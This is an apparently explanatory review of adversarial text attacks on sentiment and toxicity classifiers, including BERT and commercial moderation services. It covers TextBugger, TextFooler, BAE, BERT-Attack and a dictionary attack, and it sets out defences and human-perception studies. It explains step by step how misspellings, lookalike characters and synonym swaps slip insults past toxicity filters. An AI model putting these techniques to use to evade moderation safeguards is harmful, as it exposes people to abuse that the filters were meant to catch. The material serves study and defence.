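| Facebook fastText | 85.4% | 65.5% | 58.2% | 67.0% | 31.8% |
| ParallelDots | 92.0% | 91.7% | 82.1% | 79.6% | 79.3% |
| Aylien | 90.0% | 94.1% | 68.4% | 63.8% | 53.1% |

Amazon's service was the easiest target. TextBugger changed 1.2% of the words in each IMDB review, which is two or three words in a review of average length, and took under five seconds. Amazon labelled one review negative with 100% confidence, then positive with 89% confidence after TextBugger changed "Unfortunately", "terrible" and "weak" to "Unf0rtunately", "terrib1e" and "wea k". On Perspective, the attack lowered a comment's toxicity score from 92% to 22% by disguising two swear words and changing "hell" to "helled".

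As a control, the researchers changed 10% of the words at random in texts given to three classifiers they had trained. The label changed in only 0.5% to 2.7% of cases. Classifiers can evidently tolerate many misspellings if the words that most affect the label are left intact.

The comparison with DeepWordBug is less informative because TextBugger tests five changes for every word and stops as soon as one works, whereas DeepWordBug makes its edits without checking the results. TextBugger's perturbation rates are low partly because it stops early.

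The most effective change varied by provider. TextBugger mostly inserted spaces against Amazon and Microsoft, and mostly used lookalike characters against IBM, fastText and all five toxicity classifiers. Li and colleagues suggest that ordinary typing errors are common enough to have their own vectors in a large vocabulary, while a word like "terrib1e" is too rare. The attack seldom replaced a whole word.

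### Why the toxicity services resisted more

TextBugger's average success rate was 89% on IMDB and 90% on MR across ten sentiment services, but 66% across the five toxicity classifiers. Five providers appear in both groups, and each one's toxicity classifier was harder to fool than its sentiment classifier. Li and colleagues don't explain this. Their tables make some explanations less likely, but what follows about the cause is conjecture.

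Developers of toxicity filters have more reason to expect disguised words, and Jigsaw already knew about the 2017 misspelling attack. But only three of the five toxicity classifiers were finished commercial products. The researchers trained the other two, IBM and fastText, on the Kaggle comments, and these resisted about as well as Perspective. Perhaps the comments already included correctly labeled disguised swear words, so that any classifier trained on them learned to recognize some disguises.

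The white-box results count against that explanation. Li and colleagues trained the same three types of classifier on each dataset and attacked them with gradients:

| Classifier | IMDB | MR | Toxic comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 95.2% | 92.7% | 92.3% |
| Convolutional network | 90.5% | 85.1% | 82.5% |
| LSTM | 86.7% | 80.2% | 94.8% |

TextBugger provides the fairest comparison of the two tasks because the same people built all the classifiers. The toxicity classifiers were not consistently harder to fool than the sentiment classifiers. The attack had to change about 10% of the words in each comment, compared with 4% to 7% in IMDB reviews, but comments are also much shorter than reviews.

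The order of the search might explain why the gap appears only in the score-based attack. The white-box version ranks all the words in a text together, while the score-based version works through a whole sentence, including its unimportant words, before starting the next. This matters little for long reviews, where changing one sentence barely lowers the similarity score, or for MR snippets, which are usually a single sentence. But the Kaggle comments average 55 words, and if a comment's insults are spread over several sentences, the attack may reach the 0.8 similarity limit while it is still misspelling harmless words in the first one. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation, but it would fit the results on all three datasets.

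The labels may also have made sentiment classifiers look easier to fool than toxicity classifiers. ParallelDots has a "neutral" class for reviews but only two classes for comments. Since any wrong label counts as a success, an attack might only need to shift a negative review to "neutral".

It is also unclear which comments TextBugger attacked. Half of the comments were harmless, and misspelling can hide an insult much more easily than it can create one. If TextBugger attacked both halves, a success rate near 60% could mean that nearly all the toxic comments got past the filter and few of the harmless ones changed label. But TextBugger describes scores moving towards "non-toxic", which suggests that it attacked only the toxic half. The white-box success rates of 82% to 95% also suggest this, because they would be hard to reach if half the texts had no insult to hide.

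Attacks on sentiment classifiers can also work better in one direction than the other. In one test of DeepWordBug, Gao and colleagues found that accuracy fell to 20% on negative texts but only to 60% on positive ones. They suspect that the unknown token is often associated with one class. In a collection of emails, for example, 70% of the unknown words were in spam, so misspelling words made legitimate mail look like spam more easily than it made spam look legitimate.

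### The words it attacked, and transfer

Li and colleagues made word clouds of the words that TextBugger ranked as important. For negative IMDB reviews, the largest words included "bad", "awful", "stupid", "worst" and "terrible". For toxic comments, they were common swear words and crude insults. A human reader would pick out the same words, so an attacker could probably guess most of them without querying the classifier. Such words are also rare in a long review, which would explain why random edits seldom hit them.

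If different classifiers rely on the same words, an adversarial example made for one should often mislead another. The researchers sent the online services the examples they had made for their own three classifiers. Depending on the pair of classifiers, between 14.5% and 39.5% of the sentiment examples and between 23.1% and 54.3% of the toxicity examples transferred.

Some of this apparent transfer may be ordinary error. The highest sentiment figure, 39.5%, is for MR snippets sent to Microsoft's service, which mislabelled 32.5% of unaltered snippets. ParallelDots mislabelled 28.1% of the toxicity examples made for the LSTM, but also 27.6% of unaltered comments. The paper doesn't say whether these counts exclude texts that the service would have got wrong anyway. The Perspective results are better evidence of transfer, because Perspective mislabelled only 1.3% of unaltered comments but between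 23.1% and 38.1% of the transferred examples. That is well below the 60.1% that TextBugger achieved with access to Perspective's scores, but making the transferred examples required no queries to Perspective.

### What readers made of the edits

To check whether people would still give the altered texts their original labels, Li and colleagues showed 500 unaltered texts and 500 successful adversarial examples from IMDB and Kaggle to 297 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks. Each text received three judgements, and no worker judged more than 20 texts. The workers gave 95.5% of the unaltered texts their correct label and 94.9% of the adversarial texts their original label. Most of the mistakes in both groups came from a few ambiguous texts.

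These figures are believable for an attack that mostly makes small spelling changes, but they combine reviews and comments, so we can't tell whether one was affected more than the other. They also exclude MR, whose snippets provide less context for working out an altered word. Independent tests of other attacks have often produced worse results, especially for attacks that replace whole words.

One of the TextBugger paper's featured examples is an ambiguous review that begins "I love these awful 80's summer camp movies" and goes on to praise a film for having no plot. With six edits, TextBugger changed a classifier's label from 99.8% negative to 81.0% positive. Many readers would call the original review affectionate, in which case "positive" is a reasonable label.

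The workers also marked anything that looked suspicious. They found 30.1% of TextBugger's changes and 38.0% of the errors already in the texts. Inserted spaces were the easiest to notice. The workers often spotted a zero in place of an "o" but rarely a "1" in place of an "l". *Breaking the Reviewer* (2025), a study of attacks on language models that review academic papers, suggests that detection depends on how closely people look. Its annotators often missed DeepWordBug's misspellings when they compared long texts, but located 96% of them once they knew there had been an attack. A moderator who suspects evasion would therefore have a good chance of finding it, but reading every comment that closely would make the filter largely unnecessary.

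### Correcting the spelling first

Li and colleagues tested spelling correction by running Microsoft's context-aware spell-checker on each text before it reached the classifier. TextBugger's success rate fell from 60.1% to 35.6% against Perspective, and from 100% to 20.8% against Amazon's service on IMDB. Across the five services tested on each dataset, the average fell from 91% to 25% on IMDB, from 89% to 33% on MR and from 66% to 32% on toxic comments, so the toxicity classifiers were no longer harder to fool than the sentiment classifiers.

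One possible reason is that spell-checkers handle the words in film reviews better than they handle insults. "Terrib1e" has an obvious correction, while swear words and slang may be missing from the dictionary. The researchers did find that the spell-checker corrected fewer than 40% of the letter swaps in comments sent to Perspective and Aylien.

The test was also easier for the defence because Li and colleagues corrected adversarial examples that had been made without a spell-checker in place. An attacker who could query the classifier and spell-checker together would keep only the edits that survived correction. The type of edit also matters, as Gao and colleagues showed with a news-topic classifier that was 88% accurate on clean text. A spell-checker raised its accuracy from 12% to 82% when they inserted one letter into each chosen word, but only from 14% to 34% when they deleted two letters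 from each.

The spell-checker corrected fewer than 10% of the whole-word replacements, so Li and colleagues suggest that attackers could use more of them. This would make the attack harder to correct, but the altered texts could then keep their original labels less often. The word vectors used to find replacements, from a public set called GloVe, can place words with opposite meanings close together, so Li and colleagues go too far in saying that the vectors guarantee replacements with a similar meaning.

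In *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019) tested spelling correction against an attacker who could see its effects. Their attack made one or two character edits inside words, trying every possible edit until the label changed. A single edit reduced BERT's accuracy on SST from 90.3% to 45.8%. In a small check, human readers judged that 48 of 50 attacked reviews kept their sentiment.

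The results also complicate the earlier finding that character-based classifiers cope better with misspellings. Reading pieces of words helps with random errors, but it gives an attacker searching for the most damaging misspelling more distinct inputs to try. A word-based classifier with a fixed vocabulary turns nearly every misspelling of "beautiful" into the same unknown token, while BERT splits unfamiliar words into pieces, so every misspelling may give it a different input. The word-based classifier's accuracy fell from 79.2% to 58.6%, a smaller drop than BERT's.

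Pruthi and colleagues' defence is a separate neural network that predicts the intended word from its first letter, its last letter, an unordered count of the letters in between, and the rest of the sentence. Swapping two inner letters doesn't change the input for that word, so BERT with this defence had the same accuracy, 88.3%, with and without swaps. When the network doesn't recognise a word, it can substitute a neutral one such as "a". With this rule, BERT's accuracy was 75.0% under the strongest one-edit attack and 68.0% under the two-edit attack. Without a defence, its accuracy under the two-edit attack was 24.6%. With an ordinary spell-checker, the one-edit and two-edit figures were 67.0% and 55.0%. The neural defence lowered accuracy on clean text by two points.

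The neutral-word rule was not the most accurate at restoring words. It got 10.6% of them wrong, while a version that consulted a second, larger model got only 6.9% wrong but left BERT slightly less robust, at 73.0%. Pruthi and colleagues explain this with a quantity they call sensitivity. If an attacker can make n different edits to a sentence, and after correction these produce u distinct inputs to the classifier, then

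sensitivity = the average of u / n over many sentences

For classifiers like BERT, sensitivity was 11.3% when the corrector used the neutral-word rule and 14.7% with the more accurate version of the corrector. A less accurate corrector can be safer if it makes the same mistake every time instead of many different ones.

### Training on the attack

Li and colleagues also tried adversarial training, adding 2,000 correctly labelled adversarial examples to the training data for their own classifiers. The share of adversarial examples that misled the LSTM fell from 86.7% to 11.6% on IMDB and from 94.8% to 11.0% on toxic comments. Accuracy on clean text changed by at most about four points. The researchers warn that the method requires knowledge of the attack and many examples of it, which real attackers don't usually provide.

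TextBugger also doesn't report attacking the retrained classifiers again. Its figures show how often old adversarial examples still worked, but an attacker would look for new ones. Pruthi and colleagues repeated the search after each round of training, and BERT's accuracy under a one-edit attack rose only from 45.8% to 47.0%. The retrained classifier had learned the misspellings it had seen but was still vulnerable to misspellings of other words. The two studies used different attacks and classifiers, so the difference can't all be attributed to the repeated search, but Pruthi and colleagues' test is much closer to what a real attacker would do.

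Toxicity filters also risk raising false alarms. *TaeBench* (2024) describes a quality-checked collection of adversarial examples for toxicity classifiers. Training DistilBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, on an extended version reduced the attack success rate to 12.66%. But even with extra harmless examples in the training data, DistilBERT labelled 53% of the harmless altered texts in the test as toxic. Detoxify, a public toxicity classifier, mislabelled only 4%, so such a high rate isn't inevitable.

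### Changed services and a changed attack

Li and colleagues reported the weaknesses to the companies, which replied that they would fix them in their next versions. The 2018 services have since changed or been replaced, so the success rates don't show how well the attack would work on what Amazon or Microsoft sells now.

Researchers still use TextBugger to test new defences. *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence* (2025), for instance, uses it as one of three standard attacks, with the default settings of an open-source library called TextAttack. The library's version skips the original's sentence step and ranks all the words in a text together. It also doesn't alter very common words such as "no" and "the". The original could, and Li and colleagues found that even changing "no" to "No" affected a classifier's output. Recent results for "TextBugger" therefore usually come from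 a slightly different attack than the one that misled Amazon's service on every IMDB review.

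## TextFooler's synonym swaps against BERT

Spell-checking undid most of TextBugger's success, but it corrected fewer than one in ten of the attack's whole-word replacements. A correctly spelled synonym leaves a spell-checker nothing to correct and gives readers less reason for suspicion. It also tests a different weakness. A classifier that gets "terrib1e" wrong may not recognise the word, but one that changes its prediction when "horrific" replaces "terrible" has probably seen both words in training and learned something wrong about one of them. Synonym swaps soon became the usual test for sentiment classifiers. *destroR* (2025), a study of attacks on classifiers for Bangla text, still lists the word-swapping attacks TextFooler (2019) and BAE (2020) as standard baselines.

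### Breeding a rewrite

Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, attacked an LSTM that labelled 90% of IMDB reviews correctly. One review complained of "terrible acting, terrible plot, and terrible choice of actors". Their program changed the three uses of "terrible" to "horrific", "horrific" and "horrifying", and replaced "considered" with "regarded" and "kids" with "youngsters". The LSTM had been 78.0% confident that the original review was negative. It labelled the new version positive, with 59.8% confidence.

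Alzantot and colleagues used counter-fitted vectors because ordinary word vectors often place opposites close together. Counter-fitting adjusts existing vectors to move known synonyms closer together and known opposites apart.

The program uses a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines the better rewrites in a population to produce new ones. To make one change, it picks a word at random, favouring words with many close neighbours, and finds the eight nearest. It uses a language model to select the four that best fit the surrounding words, then keeps whichever most raises the classifier's confidence in the wrong label. It does this 60 times, starting from the original review each time, to create the first generation. For each later generation, it draws pairs of rewrites at random, favouring those closer to fooling the classifier. It combines each pair by taking each word from one rewrite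 or the other at random, then makes one more change. The best rewrite of each generation carries over unchanged. The attack fails if it needs more than 20 generations or has to change more than 20% of the words.

The population-based attack succeeded on 97% of the reviews and changed 14.7% of their words on average. Repeatedly making the same kind of change to a single copy succeeded on only 52%, so the population helped. But it requires many queries. Testing four candidates for each of 60 rewrites takes about 240 queries per generation, or nearly 5,000 over 20 generations. Researchers still use the approach, as in *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026), but TextFooler, which became the standard test, does not use a population.

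### How TextFooler picks its words

Jin and colleagues designed TextFooler, a score-based attack that goes through a text once, starting with the words that matter most.

1. Delete each word in turn, as TextBugger does, and rank the words by how much confidence in the correct label drops. Leave out very common words such as "the".
2. For the top word, find its 50 nearest neighbours among counter-fitted vectors and keep those with a cosine above 0.7.
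3. Discard any that are a different part of speech from the original.
4. Put each remaining candidate into the sentence and discard it if the semantic similarity score is too low.
5. Submit the rest to the classifier. If any of them change the label, choose the one that keeps the sentence most similar to the original, and stop.
6. If none do, keep the candidate that most lowers confidence in the correct label and go on to the next word.

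The search is greedy, meaning that it takes the best available swap at each word and never goes back to reconsider one.

The ranking formula has an extra term for words whose deletion changes the label. If Y is the correct label, Ȳ the new one and X∖w the text without word w, the importance of w is

I(w) = [F_Y(X) − F_Y(X∖w)] + [F_Ȳ(X∖w) − F_Ȳ(X)]

For all other words, only the first bracket is used. With two classes, the confidence scores add up to 1, so the two brackets are equal and the score doubles for any word whose deletion changes the label. This doesn't change the order, because deleting such a word already causes a larger drop in confidence than deleting any word that leaves the label unchanged. The second bracket can affect the order only with three or more classes.

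TextFooler's released code differs from the paper. According to comments in the source code of TextAttack, which includes its own version of the attack, the cosine cutoff was 0.5, so TextFooler could use looser synonyms than the paper describes. A second error made the attack stricter. The sentence filter was supposed to divide the angle between two sentence vectors by π before applying its threshold, but the code omits this step. As a result, it accepts angles only up to 0.5 radians, or about 29 degrees, while the intended filter would have accepted angles of up to 90 degrees and let through almost anything.

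Like the pseudocode in the original paper, TextAttack's implementation of TextFooler compares each new sentence with its previous version rather than with the original text, so small changes can add up. It also skips this check for texts of fewer than 15 words, which would include some MR snippets.

### One snippet, step by step

Jin and colleagues give this example from MR: "The characters, cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality." TextFooler changed "contrived situations" to "engineered circumstances" and "totally" to "fully", which changed the label an LSTM gave the sentence. The paper doesn't give the confidence scores or the intermediate steps. The table below illustrates how the search works, using invented scores, swap order and rejected candidates.

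| Stage | Candidates, with invented confidence in "negative" | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.94 | – |
| Ranking by deletion | without "contrived" 0.72; without "totally" 0.81; without "situations" 0.86; the rest above 0.90 | start with "contrived" |
| Replace "contrived" | "engineered" 0.75; "fabricated" 0.88 | "engineered" |
| Replace "totally" | "fully" 0.58; "completely" 0.73 | "fully" |
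| Replace "situations" | "circumstances" 0.46; "conditions" 0.41 | "circumstances" |

For each of the first two words, no candidate brings the score below 0.5, so TextFooler picks the one that lowers it most. For the third, both candidates change the label, so TextFooler instead picks the one that keeps the sentence closer in meaning to the original. If that is "circumstances", TextFooler uses it even though "conditions" lowers the score further. The attack then stops with the score just below 0.5.

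"Engineered" is a little milder than "contrived", but the characters are still estranged from reality and the snippet is plainly negative. The rewrite changes three of the snippet's 12 words, or 25%, compared with an average of about 15% for this classifier on MR.

### What the swaps did to BERT

BERT was the strongest of the three types of classifier that Jin and colleagues attacked. They used 1,000 test texts from each dataset, so the clean accuracies differ slightly from those for the full test sets.

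| Classifier | Dataset | Clean accuracy | After-attack accuracy | Words changed | Queries per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | MR | 78.0% | 2.8% | 14.3% | 123 |
| LSTM | MR | 80.7% | 3.1% | 14.9% | 126 |
| BERT | MR | 86.0% | 11.5% | 16.7% | 166 |
| Convolutional network | IMDB | 89.2% | 0.0% | 3.5% | 524 |
| LSTM | IMDB | 89.8% | 0.3% | 5.1% | 666 |
| BERT | IMDB | 90.9% | 13.6% | 6.1% | 1,134 |

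For BERT, these figures amount to an attack success rate of 87% on MR and 85% on IMDB. BERT held out better than the older networks but still failed on most texts. The attack changed about three words in an average MR snippet and about 13 in an average IMDB review. (Jin and colleagues write that ten or fewer were enough on IMDB, but the perturbation rates support this only for the convolutional network.)

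To test how much the ranking mattered, they changed the same share of words but picked them at random. BERT's accuracy on MR fell only to 68.3%, so most of the damage comes from finding the few words that BERT relies on. The loss of nearly 18 points is still far more than TextBugger's random edits caused, partly because the program still chose the most damaging synonym for each word. Three random words in a 20-word snippet will also quite often include an important one.

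The sentence filter made less difference to the results. Without it, accuracy fell to 6.2% on MR and 11.2% on IMDB, but some of the swaps were nonsense. For instance, the last word of "like a south of the border melrose place" became "mise" without the filter and "spot" with it.

Jin and colleagues also compared TextFooler with earlier attacks on IMDB. They report that it had a 99.7% success rate against an LSTM with 5.1% of words changed, compared with 97.0% and 14.7% for Alzantot and colleagues' genetic attack. But Alzantot and colleagues had limited reviews to 100 words, so their 14.7% is about 15 words, while 5.1% of an average full review is about 11. The comparison also includes an 86.7% success rate for the white-box version of TextBugger.

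TextFooler also benefited from looser filters. TextAttack's documentation notes that a higher success rate can come from a better search, better replacements or weaker constraints, and that only a test with the same constraints can separate them. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) ran such a test in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* and found that the genetic search succeeded more often than TextFooler's. So TextFooler's main advance was to make synonym attacks efficient enough to run on thousands of texts. Morris and colleagues also found that many of its rewrites changed the meaning, and that filters strict enough to prevent this cut its success rate by more than 70 percentage points.

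### Retraining on the rewrites

Alzantot and colleagues tried to make an LSTM more robust to synonym swaps through adversarial training with 1,000 of their rewritten reviews. The retrained model labelled nearly all of those rewrites correctly but was no harder to attack on new reviews.

Jin and colleagues collected the rewrites of MR training snippets that had misled BERT, added them to the training data with their correct labels, retrained BERT from scratch and repeated the attack. After-attack accuracy rose only from 11.5% to 18.7%, and TextFooler had to change 21.0% of the words instead of 16.7%. The seven-point gain in accuracy is uncertain, because robustness can vary noticeably between runs of the same training procedure.

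Adversarial training leaves classifiers vulnerable partly because each review has so many possible variants. If a review has ten replaceable words and each has five acceptable synonyms, there are 6^10 possible versions, or about 60 million. Adversarial training typically adds one of them to the training data. The classifier can learn that this version is negative without learning anything about the rest, so the next attack can use one of those.

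If a synonym swap turns a complaint into praise, training on the rewritten text with its original label teaches the classifier a mistake. This may be why Morris and colleagues found that training on TextFooler's rewrites lowered accuracy, while training on rewrites that had passed stricter filters did not.

*Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models* (2021) presents A2T, a training method built around an attack that produces rewrites quickly, which allows more retraining. It made classifiers more robust to several kinds of attack and in some cases more accurate on ordinary text, a better result than either of the earlier experiments. However, *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms* (2025) still describes defences that hold up against new attacks as a challenge.

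### Is the fault in the data or in the classifier?

The three classifiers learned from the same IMDB reviews. If "totally" happens to appear mostly in negative reviews in the training data and "fully" does not, all three could pick up the same false clue, and a rewrite that exploits it in one should work on the others. Jin and colleagues measured each classifier's accuracy on rewrites made for another, where higher accuracy means less transfer.

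| IMDB rewrites made for | Accuracy of the convolutional network | Accuracy of the LSTM | Accuracy of BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | – | 84.9% | 90.2% |
| LSTM | 74.9% | – | 87.9% |
| BERT | 84.1% | 85.1% | – |

BERT correctly labelled 88% to 90% of the rewrites made to fool the other classifiers, close to its 90.9% on unaltered reviews. Jin and colleagues conclude that rewrites made to fool BERT, the more accurate classifier, transfer better. Their IMDB results don't support this, because the convolutional network misclassified a larger share of the rewrites made for the LSTM than of those made for BERT.

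This seems to suggest that the weakness lies in each classifier rather than in the data. BERT mostly doesn't share the LSTM's error with "fully". But the test is severe because TextFooler stops as soon as the label changes, so its rewrites tend to fall just past one classifier's threshold. A second classifier could have the same weakness, with its confidence in the correct label dropping from 0.95 to 0.55 on the same rewrite, and still count as unaffected. Confidence scores would show whether this happened, but Jin and colleagues report only accuracy.

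The low transfer rates show that a finished rewrite is specific to the classifier it was built to fool. The classifiers may still share flaws, since the same method easily misled all three. They may be vulnerable to changes in many of the same words but differ in how much weight they give each one.

### Substitutes from a masked language model

TextFooler uses the same list of synonyms for a word in every sentence. "Poor" can mean "bad" or "short of money", so a fixed list may offer "broke" as a replacement in "The restaurant service was poor". *BAE* (Garg and Ramakrishnan, 2020) uses this example to argue for choosing replacements based on context.

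BERT can suggest replacement words because it was originally trained partly to fill in missing ones. Before developers turn it into a classifier, it is a masked language model, which takes a sentence with a gap and gives every word in its vocabulary a probability of filling that gap. BAE ranks the words in a sentence by how much deleting each one affects the classifier's prediction, hides the most important one and takes the 50 words to which BERT gives the highest probability. It keeps those that are the same part of speech as the original and leave the sentence with a semantic similarity score of at least 0.8, then proceeds much like TextFooler.

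BERT suggests words that fit the context, and opposites fit very well. Garg and Ramakrishnan point out that BERT may suggest replacing "good" with "bad" in "the food was good". Only the similarity filter can block such swaps, and it can miss them.

BAE can also insert a new word next to an important one. The table shows BERT's accuracy in Garg and Ramakrishnan's tests.

| Attack on BERT | MR | IMDB |
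|---|---|---|
| None | 85.3% | 85.0% |
| TextFooler | 30.7% | 32.0% |
| BAE, replacing only | 44.1% | 46.0% |
| BAE, inserting only | 32.1% | 31.0% |
| BAE, replacing and then inserting at the same place | 19.2% | 16.0% |

BAE's replacements alone were weaker than TextFooler. Garg and Ramakrishnan suggest that this is because the attacker and the classifier both started from the same BERT model, so words that the attacker rates as likely don't change the classifier's output very much. Adding insertions made up the difference. The classifier correctly labelled "This film offers many delights and surprises" as positive, but it labelled "This beautiful movie offers many pleasant delights and surprises" as negative, even though the added words were positive. TextFooler turned the same sentence into the less fluent "This flick citations disparate revel and surprises". In a human evaluation on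 three datasets, annotators gave the original sentiment to 84% to 85% of BAE's replacement-only rewrites, 79% to 83% of TextFooler's rewrites, and 90% to 96% of the unaltered texts.

(TextFooler left BERT at 30.7% on MR in these tests and at 11.5% in its own paper. Both the classifier and the settings can differ between papers, so a figure from one is hard to compare with a figure from another.)

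*BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) uses a masked language model to find replacement words, but without masking the original word. If "cat" is masked in "I like the cat", "dog" fits as well as "cat". The attack therefore leaves the word in place, so that it influences the model's predictions for that position, and takes the most probable words as candidates. This also saves time, because one pass through the model produces candidates for every word in the text. If BERT splits a rare word into pieces, the attack combines candidates for the pieces and keeps the most plausible combinations.

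For sentiment tasks, the attack uses a dictionary to remove antonyms, because the language model doesn't distinguish them from synonyms. A dictionary only lists conventional opposites, so it would catch "good" and "bad", but probably not "amateurish" and "enthusiastic". Li, Ma and colleagues acknowledge that antonyms and irrelevant words sometimes get through.

They compared three attacks on BERT with IMDB reviews. The genetic attack's figures come from only 50 reviews because it is so slow.

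| Attack | After-attack accuracy | Words changed | Queries | Seconds per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic attack | 45.7% | 4.9% | 6,493 | 2,582 |
| TextFooler | 13.6% | 6.1% | 1,134 | 42 |
| BERT-Attack | 11.4% | 4.4% | 454 | 16 |

BERT-Attack lowered accuracy slightly more than TextFooler while changing about nine words per review instead of 13 and using well under half as many queries. One rewrite turned "I highly recommend it" into "I inordinately recommend it", and the label went from positive to negative. A larger version of BERT was no safer, with accuracy falling from 98.2% to 12.4%. In a check on 100 IMDB reviews and their rewrites, the majority verdict of three readers matched the correct label for 91% of the originals and 85% of the rewrites.

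TextFooler's rewrites were more likely to fool a second classifier if it was related to the one they were made for. BERT correctly labelled 83% of the rewrites made for an LSTM, but only 71% of those made for the larger BERT. This suggests that some weaknesses come from the design and early training the two versions share, not only from the reviews or from chance in a single training run.

### A dictionary of ready-made swaps

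All these attacks start from scratch with every review, although many reviews contain the same important words. Enhos, Wein and Alfeld (2025), in *Minimizing Queries, Maximizing Impact*, collect successful swaps in advance and look them up later. They took the 200 most frequent IMDB words, leaving out names and very common words such as "the", and ran a modified TextFooler on reviews containing them. For each swap of a word w for w′ they then calculated

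Score = C + L + F − S ± ε

where C is the drop in confidence in the correct label, F is the number of times this swap changed the label divided by the number of times the program replaced w with any word at all, and S measures the change in meaning according to BERT's sentence vectors. L comes from an adapted version of LIME, a technique that fits a simple linear model to a classifier's outputs in order to estimate what each word contributes. The last term, ε, raises or lowers the score according to how the swap has done in earlier attacks.

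Positive and negative reviews have separate dictionaries with little overlap. Changing "brilliant" to "brainy" helps turn a positive label negative, but the reverse swap doesn't reliably turn a negative label positive. During an attack, the program looks for text that contains high-scoring words and applies the best swaps, up to 30, until the label changes. Then it undoes any unnecessary swaps.

TextFooler succeeded in 99.70% of its attacks against BERT on IMDB, using an average of 27.49 queries and changing 5.35% of the words. Five English teachers judged 100 of the rewrites and on average gave 95.6 of them the original label, though they often called the writing "clunky" or unnatural.

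Dictionaries of swaps transfer well between classifiers, although finished rewrites transferred poorly between those Jin and colleagues tested. Using swaps collected from BERT and not yet adjusted to the new target, the attack succeeded on 96.8% of reviews against a convolutional network and 96.4% against a recurrent one. This is an easier test than sending finished rewrites, because the attacker still queries the target and keeps swapping until something works. Still, the results suggest that classifiers trained on the same reviews are vulnerable to changes in many of the same words.

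The classifiers differ in which swaps work best. Enhos and colleagues built a defence that reverses suspicious swaps and takes a majority vote over the restored versions. When they protected the convolutional network with swaps collected from that same network, it labelled 90.5% of unaltered reviews correctly, compared with 62.3% when the swaps came from BERT. The shared training data probably explains why so many of the same words are risky, while each classifier determines how much a given swap matters.

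The 27.49 queries do not include those used to build the dictionaries. Enhos and colleagues describe running the modified TextFooler on 100 reviews for each of the 200 words until it had made 100 successful attacks. If that means 100 for every review, building the dictionaries took at least two million queries. They argue that an attacker does this work only once, which is reasonable for someone who plans to attack thousands of reviews but less so for someone whose queries to the target are limited. Such an attacker could build the dictionaries on a similar classifier instead, and in that setting the attack succeeded 97.7% of the time with 31 queries.

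The best result also came after 2,000 practice attacks on reviews from the test set, which adjusted the scores. Without them the attack succeeded 98.51% of the time and needed 29.11 queries, so the practice made little difference. The target may have mattered more, since Enhos and colleagues trained their BERT on 1,000 reviews, while the standard IMDB training set has 25,000.

Enhos and colleagues ran TextFooler in a setting that differed greatly from the 2019 paper's. It succeeded on 99.01% of reviews, compared with about 85% in 2019, using 106.73 queries instead of 1,134 and changing 14.06% of the words instead of 6.1%. Ranking every word of an average IMDB review by deletion would take 216 queries before the first swap, so Enhos and colleagues must have used shorter texts, ranked only some of the words or counted queries differently. In their experiment, the dictionary attack needed about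 a quarter of TextFooler's queries, and about 30% fewer than the attack with the next-lowest count, which used 39.26.

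## Whether readers still see the original meaning

The inventors of word-swapping attacks usually asked only a few people to check the results. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023) reports that two people judged TextFooler's rewrites, and three each judged BAE's and BERT-Attack's. Dyrmishi and her colleagues ran a much larger study of nine word-based attacks, with 378 adult readers. The readers gave the correct label to 71.86% of the rewrites, compared with 88.78% of the unaltered texts.

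### Nine attacks and 378 readers

The researchers attacked DistilBERT classifiers trained on IMDB, Rotten Tomatoes or Yelp (reviews of local businesses) and collected 25,283 rewrites that changed the classifier's label. They selected about 3,000 of these, each at most 50 words long, with perturbation rates of up to 40%. They recruited 178 readers through LinkedIn, university networks and similar channels, and paid another 200 through Prolific, a site for recruiting research participants. Most readers were native or professional-level speakers of English, and proficiency did not affect how well they labelled the texts.

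Each reader first saw five rewrites and five unaltered texts, one at a time in shuffled order, and never saw both versions of the same text. They labelled each text positive or negative and said whether a person had written it or a computer had altered it. Later they compared four other rewrites with their originals.

| Attack | How it finds replacements | Correct label | Judged computer-altered |
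|---|---|---|---|
| IGA | Evolutionary search | 87.5% | 59.1% |
| Kuleshov | Greedy search | 86.8% | 63.9% |
| TextFooler | Greedy search | 85.9% | 61.5% |
| FGA | Evolutionary search | 84.2% | 46.5% |
| PWWS | Greedy search | 74.8%* | 65.5% |
| BERT-Attack | Masked language model | 71.1%* | 63.9% |
| PSO | Evolutionary search | 63.5%* | 68.5% |
| BAE | Masked language model | 55.4%* | 50.6% |
| CLARE | Masked language model | 55.4%* | 55.9% |
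| Unaltered texts | – | 88.8% | 21.4% |

Readers identified the original label significantly less often for the five attacks marked with an asterisk than for the unaltered texts. For BAE and CLARE, their accuracy was close to the 50% expected from guessing. The other four attacks may also have lowered accuracy slightly, since a drop of four or five points could easily go undetected with only about 90 to 230 judgements per attack.

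IGA, FGA and TextFooler all limit how far apart the vectors of the old and new words may be, and most of the texts they altered kept their original labels. The three attacks that take candidates from a masked language model are all in the bottom five for keeping labels. Two of them, BAE and CLARE, also aroused less suspicion than most of the other attacks. Both results would make sense if the language models often suggest opposites, which read naturally but reverse the meaning.

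### "Never manages" and "still manages"

Asthana and colleagues give an example of a BAE rewrite that reverses the original meaning. The original SST-2 sentence says that a film has a few characters and ideas, "but it never manages to put them on the same path". RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT, labelled it negative with 91.1% confidence. After BAE changed "never" to "still", RoBERTa labelled it positive with 98.2% confidence.

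Only one of the sentence's 42 words is different, a perturbation rate of about 2%. The original word and its replacement are both adverbs that fit the sentence, and the 41 unchanged words keep the similarity score high. The rewrite therefore passes all of BAE's checks, and the software records a successful attack. But the new sentence says that the film does bring its ideas together, which is mild praise. "Positive" is arguably the correct label, in which case RoBERTa made no mistake.

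Another of BAE's rewrites from the same benchmark started from a review that likened watching a film to biting into a plum and finding "rotten pulp and living worms". BAE changed "rotten" to "fresh", and RoBERTa's label went from negative to positive, with 55.3% confidence. The worms still make the review negative, so this is a real adversarial example, even though "fresh" is nearly the opposite of "rotten". An antonym dictionary like BERT-Attack's would probably block this valid swap.

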